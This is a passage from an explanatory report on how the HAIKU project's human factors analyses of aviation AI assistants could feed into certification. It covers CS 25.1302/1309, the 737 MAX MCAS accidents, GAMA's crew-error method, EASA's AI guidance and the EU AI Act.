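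Each HAIKU assistant had its own review team, so the project's results do not show whether a different team would find the same hazards in the same assistant. SESAR's issue counts varied widely, partly because of the specialists involved, which gives some cause for concern about reliability.

Simple percentages can make two teams look more consistent than they are. Suppose each team answers "yes" to 80 per cent of the requirements and "no" to the rest. Even if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 68 per cent of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84 per cent, a measure called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they have filled:

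> kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The teams' agreement would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect. They should look at the questions on which they differ, since these probably need clearer wording or a defined standard of evidence.

The main evidence for HAIKU's process comes from the people who developed it, and Kirwan wrote or co-wrote the principal accounts. According to his 2025 paper, the data are unavailable for privacy reasons, although later publications may release more. Outside researchers therefore have to rely largely on his summaries.

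SafeTeam, another EU project, has developed a similar approach. According to CORDIS, it has three phases: a hierarchical task analysis with interviews, a set of design principles for working with autonomous systems, and a question-based assessment of the design. The resemblance suggests HAIKU's choice of steps is sensible. But SafeTeam has its own use cases, including an assistant for en-route air traffic control, so its work does not show whether HAIKU's process finds the right hazards.

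Researchers could run a controlled comparison without two complete assistants. They could build a mock-up of ISA with, say, ten deliberate flaws, such as a clock that starts before the display has shown the new order. Several teams would examine it using HAIKU's process, while others would spend the same number of hours on an ordinary design review with controllers. The researchers could then count how many flaws each team found and how often teams using the same method found the same ones. The flaws would have to vary in how hard they are to find, and somebody outside HAIKU should choose them, since the developers might unintentionally pick flaws that their own questions cover.

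## How the analyses feed into certification

A manufacturer seeking to install COMBI in an airliner would have to follow different rules from an air traffic service provider seeking to use ISA in its tower. The same finding, such as a warning that people overlook, can therefore matter more under one set of rules than under the other.

### Cockpits and control towers follow different routes

An aircraft manufacturer applies to EASA in Europe, or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, for a type certificate or for approval of a change to an already certified type. Early in the project, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on which rules apply and on the "means of compliance", the analyses and tests that will show that the design meets each rule. For a large airliner, the rules include CS 25.1302, on equipment that the crew use, and CS 25.1309, on system failures.

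Air traffic equipment follows a newer route, under two EU regulations from 2023. One covers certifying or declaring the equipment, and the other covers approving the organisations that design or produce it. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) concerns both. A declaration is the manufacturer's own statement that the design complies.

The service provider, which for ISA would be Skyway, then has to assess the change to its own operation, including equipment, procedures and people. EASA points out that this assessment covers the effect on controllers from a safety perspective but not necessarily from a human factors one, and towers have no equivalent of CS 25.1302 to cover human factors.

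If controllers in the tower kept missing ISA's arrows, somebody would have to show that a missed arrow endangers aircraft, whereas the authority could object to an equivalent cockpit display simply because it is hard to use. The task blueprint helps to show the danger by tracing the missed arrow to a KLM take-off planned on the old runway order.

### How an assumption about the crew enters a safety assessment

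CS 25.1302 and its US counterpart cover equipment that pilots use from their seats. Paragraphs (a) to (c) are meant to make the equipment usable, so that its design causes fewer errors. Trained, rested and attentive pilots will still make errors, so paragraph (d) requires the equipment to help them manage those that the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. That paragraph excludes slips in manual flying, recklessness, malice and actions under threat.

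CS 25.1309 deals with failures. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

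The row the analyst chooses determines how rare the failure must be, and the choice often depends on what the crew will do. Suppose a fault pushes the nose down once in a million flight hours. If the analyst assumes the crew will correct it within seconds, the effect is major and the fault is ten times rarer than the limit. If the crew may not correct it in time, the effect is catastrophic and the same fault is a thousand times too frequent.

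An applicant could try to close this gap by counting the crew as a barrier. The crew could then miss the fault no more than once in 1,000 occurrences. To claim this with 95 per cent confidence, the applicant would need 2,995 independent trials without a miss, leaving aside the rule on single failures. By comparison, HAIKU's first FOCUS trial had five pilots. A simulator can quickly show that an assumption about pilots is wrong, but it cannot realistically confirm one to this standard.

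Certification guidance mostly avoids assigning probabilities to crew errors. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), quotes FAA guidance that in most cases applicants cannot predict these probabilities. Anyone who uses a number has to show that the method behind it is valid. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves an assumption about the crew unquantified in a calculation that otherwise uses probabilities as small as one in a billion.

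### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how much can depend on that assumption. Both centred on the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional automation, not AI. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The original version relied on one sensor at a time.

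Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the control column and the trim switches, and if necessary follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It expected them to react in about four seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that such a fault produces.

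Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people.

| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| The stabiliser's movement would be easy to recognise | A shaking control column and unreliable airspeed and altitude readings came from the same faulty sensor |
| Pilots would correct the movement with the column and trim | MCAS could start again five seconds after each trim correction |
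| A memorised procedure would deal with a persistent fault | The Ethiopian crew cut off the electric trim, but at their high speed could not move the stabiliser by hand |

The Lion Air pilots also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. But the Ethiopian crew carried out part of the response Boeing expected and still crashed. The safety assessment had underestimated both how long pilots would need to choose the response and how hard it would be to carry out.

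In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that pilots might receive, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted manufacturers of other US-certified airliners to do the same. The NTSB also asked for validated methods of checking such assumptions, new rules requiring manufacturers to use them, and diagnostic aids that show pilots which of several warnings matters most. Finally, it asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators.

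Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It directs the FAA to require that significant changes to an existing airliner undergo a safety assessment based on realistic pilot response times. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. When the Act passed, the FAA had already approved a redesigned MCAS that compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading.

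In 2024 the FAA revised its rule and guidance on system failures. The wording GAMA quotes requires systems to tell the crew about unsafe conditions in time for them to respond, and requires the systems' controls and displays to minimise errors that could create further hazards. The method the NTSB wanted has been harder to produce. Five years after the NTSB made its recommendations, GAMA still advised applicants to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how often crews will make errors.

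When HAIKU's team introduces a disturbance into the task blueprint, it traces the resulting failure to everything that reaches the person, a step that Boeing's simulator tests omitted. A team testing COMBI should therefore simulate the fault behind a wrong recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. If an outdated weather feed makes COMBI suggest a fogbound airport, the same feed may show the crew clear skies when they check. A trial that changed only the recommendation would make the error look easier to catch than it is.

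### GAMA's method for predicting crew errors

US and European rules already required applicants to deal with crew errors, but in 2023 GAMA's human factors group found no industry guidance on how to analyse them. It recommended that the industry write some after reviewing reports on the 737 MAX accidents, and published its own method as Publication 22 in December 2024. The method has six main steps:

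1. Define the aircraft, crew and operating conditions that the analysis assumes.
2. Break down the crew's tasks.
3. Identify the errors that pilots could make in each task, such as doing it too late, in the wrong direction or on the wrong control.
4. Rate the severity of each error without any protection.
5. Identify what would help the crew to prevent the error, or to notice it and recover.
6. Rate the severity again with that help, and decide whether it is acceptable.

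A crew might choose a suitable airport from COMBI's list but touch the line below it by mistake. If nobody notices, the aircraft might head for an airport it doesn't have enough fuel to reach, which the team could rate as hazardous. The designers could make COMBI show the selected airport's name and distance, and require both pilots to confirm them. If the team finds that the crew would then notice the slip within a minute, it might rate the effect as minor.

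GAMA recommends accepting errors in normal conditions if their severity is major or less. If no protection reduces an error's severity to that level, the applicant may still argue that the error is too unlikely to be reasonably expected in service. The error list resembles HAZOP's guidewords, but the severity ratings use the same scale as system failure assessments. HAIKU's published failure analyses have no such ratings, and adding them would make the findings easier for a certification team to use.

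The method fits less well when a crew accepts wrong advice from COMBI. A system-safety analyst would look at the wrong recommendation, and a human factors analyst at the crew's acceptance of it. GAMA sets no acceptable severity for errors made while responding to a failure, because the failure already has its own severity. A learned model can also give a wrong answer when no component has failed, so each analyst could expect the other to deal with the case. A team should examine the wrong advice and its acceptance as one event, and agree beforehand who is responsible for the analysis.

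GAMA also recommends looking at one crew error at a time. This keeps the work manageable, but over-reliance can affect both pilots at once, and then a cross-check between them offers little protection.

The analysis assumes that the crew have trained on the equipment, but participants in HAIKU's trials had no training in recognising aberrant AI behaviour. An applicant would have to develop that training before taking credit for a pilot's ability to spot COMBI's mistakes.

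GAMA wants the analysis team to know human factors, piloting, system design and system safety. HAIKU's review team has an AI developer but no designated system-safety specialist. An applicant would want both, because the developer can explain how COMBI might choose a closed airport and the safety specialist can trace how that would affect the aircraft.

GAMA argues that such an analysis can cover more errors than tests can, because many errors are too rare to appear in a few simulator sessions and telling pilots about them in advance changes how they behave. It still expects that simulator or flight tests may be needed to check whether the analysis missed anything.

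GAMA submitted Publication 22 to the FAA, EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, but this does not imply that they endorse it. GAMA presents the method as a resource that companies may adapt. Each applicant has to agree on the scope and detail of its analysis with the authority.

### What EASA wants from an AI assistant

In its 2024 guidance, EASA treats CS 25.1302 as a valid starting point for AI that supports a human decision, and as a basis for further requirements where person and AI share tasks. AI that only organises information for the pilot needs nothing beyond the existing human factors rules. For AI that helps with a choice, EASA adds objectives on operational explainability, and for human-AI teaming it adds objectives on cooperation, speech, errors and failures. Several of them bear directly on HAIKU's assistants:

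| EASA's objective | Application to an assistant |
|---|---|
| The user can judge from the explanation whether a decision is appropriate (EXP-12) | "Take-off window too short" does not help a controller detect a wrong landing prediction |
| The timing of explanations suits the urgency of the situation (EXP-15) | FOCUS's written summary was of no use to pilots who had no time to read it |
| The user learns of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19) | ISA warns that an aircraft is faster than any in its training data |
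| The system can ask the user to cross-check a decision that procedures require someone to validate (HF-04) | ISA asks for an answer before it changes the order near the runway |
| The system can act on a rejected proposal (corollary to HF-05) | After a rejection, COMBI looks for a different airport |
| The system detects poor decisions in time-critical situations and alerts the user (HF-07) | COMBI warns a crew who choose an airport beyond their fuel range |

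EASA aims its teaming objectives mainly at collaborative systems, but it also says that users of cooperative systems such as ISA need timely feedback and a chance to check or veto a decision. ISA's time limit would meet this need only if busy controllers noticed the change in time.

HF-07 could make over-reliance worse. EASA suggests that a system might recognise time pressure from a user's voice or rate of inputs, compare the user's decision with alternatives and propose a better one. In the Hanover experiment, the aid had no data on diverted traffic. If it had monitored the pilots' choices, it could have warned those who rightly avoided Hanover that they were making a mistake. A designer who implements HF-07 therefore needs to measure how often the alert is wrong and whether wrong alerts lead pilots to abandon good decisions.

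The explainability objectives also conflict in places. EASA acknowledges that a detailed explanation takes effort to absorb and that a very short one may not be understood. It proposes adapting the amount of detail to the situation and the user's expertise, and letting the user ask for more. This is sensible, but it doesn't give assessors a fixed standard for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

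EASA's objective on recording is more concrete. Recorded data should let investigators reconstruct the inputs, outputs and interactions before an incident, and identify when communication between user and system deteriorated. ISA would at least have to record what the display showed, when, and whether the controller responded.

EASA's guidance is provisional. The agency calls its suggested ways of meeting the objectives "anticipated" means of compliance and states that following them does not guarantee approval.

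### Rules still in preparation in late 2026

According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA has already applied the guidance in its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the ordinary rules do not cover. An applicant can therefore begin before general rules exist, but has to settle more of the details with EASA case by case.

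Rulemaking task RMT.0742 covers the general rules. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's slides on the proposal show over-reliance moving into the human factors material. This is sensible because simulator trials like HAIKU's can measure over-reliance.

*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and write this generic framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA gave regulators in Asia and the Pacific a list of its recent work, which included NPA 2025-07 and the June draft of the next concept paper, but no second proposal. An applicant in late 2026 therefore has only draft specifications and non-binding guidance. EASA describes the June draft as the last concept paper planned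 under its current roadmap, so the remaining work is mostly turning guidance into rules.

The FAA is at an earlier stage than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no new requirements. The FAA intends to work within existing aviation rules and introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower. It also warns against personifying AI, because treating a program as a colleague can obscure which person or company is responsible. An applicant may therefore have to describe COMBI to EASA as human-AI teaming and to the FAA as a tool. The evidence could be much the same for both, since either authority would want to know whether pilots notice a wrong recommendation.

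### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act mostly affects aircraft indirectly. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by certain existing laws. The requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, are not among them. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

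The duty to help users "remain aware" of automation bias would therefore bind COMBI's manufacturer, as an aircraft supplier, only through aviation rules. The phrase "taken into account" leaves the Commission and EASA some freedom in how they write those rules.

Lawyers have to interpret two other phrases in the EU AI Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *Aerospace Industry* predicts that many aerospace AI systems will count as high-risk because they form part of certified aircraft. But the aviation entry in the Act's list of product laws refers to unmanned aircraft, so whether it applies to crewed airliners is open to argument. The Act's definition of a "safety component" has also changed. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the term should cover only AI that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. COMBI would probably qualify because it influences where an aircraft lands, while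 HAIKU's chatbot for airport passengers probably would not.

The change came with the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The package also extends the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which concern aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces their text. The legislators called this a technical correction and left aviation's own authorities and approval procedures in place.

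The original articles dealt with airworthiness, air traffic services and drones. The extension is useful for human factors because an assistant such as ISA also depends on how controllers train, and the rules on their training now come under the same duty. EASA published NPA 2025-07 before the extension, and the proposal concentrates on the areas that the original Article 108 covered, but EASA designed the framework so that it could later apply to others.

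The AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan has written that it does. The Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation, and sets requirements for others, but it does not exclude any type of model from aviation. EASA's roadmap covers generative AI based on large language models, and EASA planned to discuss these models at its AI conference in September 2026.

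Kirwan's statement is more convincing as a practical forecast, because a developer can hardly test a model across its whole operational design domain when users can type or say anything. Pilots may also object. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that ECA, the European pilots' association, considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or track their decisions.

The obstacle depends on what the model does. If a language model chose COMBI's airports, the applicant would have to show that its choices were safe. If it only turned a pilot's spoken question into a search of approved airport data, the display could repeat the interpreted question for the pilot to confirm. A misunderstanding could still waste time or hide an option, but the assurance task would be much smaller.

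### Turning HAIKU's outputs into evidence

HAIKU's process produces four kinds of record, and each could support a different part of an application:

| Output | Claim it could support | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements record | The designers considered the user's role, information and training | Pass marks, and stronger evidence behind each "yes" |
| Task blueprint | The application describes the human tasks completely and allows enough time for them | Measured times and checks against real work |
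| Failure log from SHELL, HAZOP or STPA | The team identified credible failures and protected against them | Severity ratings, and a link from each failure to a requirement and a test |
| Simulator results | Trained users can perform the tasks and recover from specified failures | Enough representative users, a comparison group and the final version of the design |

A certification claim needs several of these together. Suppose Skyway claims that controllers will recover safely if ISA loses its connection. The failure log identifies the loss, the blueprint shows which information disappears and when, and a requirement specifies the warning. A simulator trial then tests whether controllers respond to it. Without the trial, Skyway has a plausible design but has not shown that controllers will recover safely, and an assessor needs the failure log to see why the team tested this failure and not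 others.

None of the four records shows that the learned model is good enough. For ISA, the developers would need evidence that the landing data represent the airport's traffic and weather, that predictions are accurate on landings the model has not seen, and that small changes in the input do not change the output much. EASA covers this under learning assurance, which is separate from human factors. An application would also have to address cybersecurity and the reliability of the surrounding software and hardware.

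The human factors work can help decide how accurate the model must be. For example, if simulator trials suggest that controllers can usually recover when a predicted landing time is 15 seconds wrong, but not when it is 40 seconds wrong, the developers know which errors to count. An assessor would learn little from an average error of 10 seconds if one prediction in 200 were wrong by 40.

Evidence can also become out of date. HAIKU's process is meant to change the design after each finding, and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) assessment framework also feeds results back into design. These changes are useful during development, but each one can invalidate an earlier result. For example, the first FOCUS trial took place before the designers added spoken callouts, so its ratings do not reflect the callouts' effect on pilots. GAMA recommends submitting an error analysis only when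 the applicant plans no further changes that would invalidate it.

An applicant using either approach would therefore have to label each result with the design version it came from. After a change, the team would decide which results still hold and repeat the others. A new colour for ISA's arrows might require only another noticing test, while a new rule for the controller's silence would affect the blueprint, the failure log and most of the simulator trials.

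Because the review team includes the designers, an authority may also want some evidence from outside it. EASA advises regulators to consider what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. For a HAIKU-style application, the decisive simulator trials are the best candidates for independent assessment, because someone who took no part in the design can count missed warnings.

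No published account describes a product that an authority has certified or approved for operation on the basis of HAIKU's process. The first AI approvals in European aviation may well be for simpler functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn of a runway overrun or detect other aircraft as the likely first candidates.
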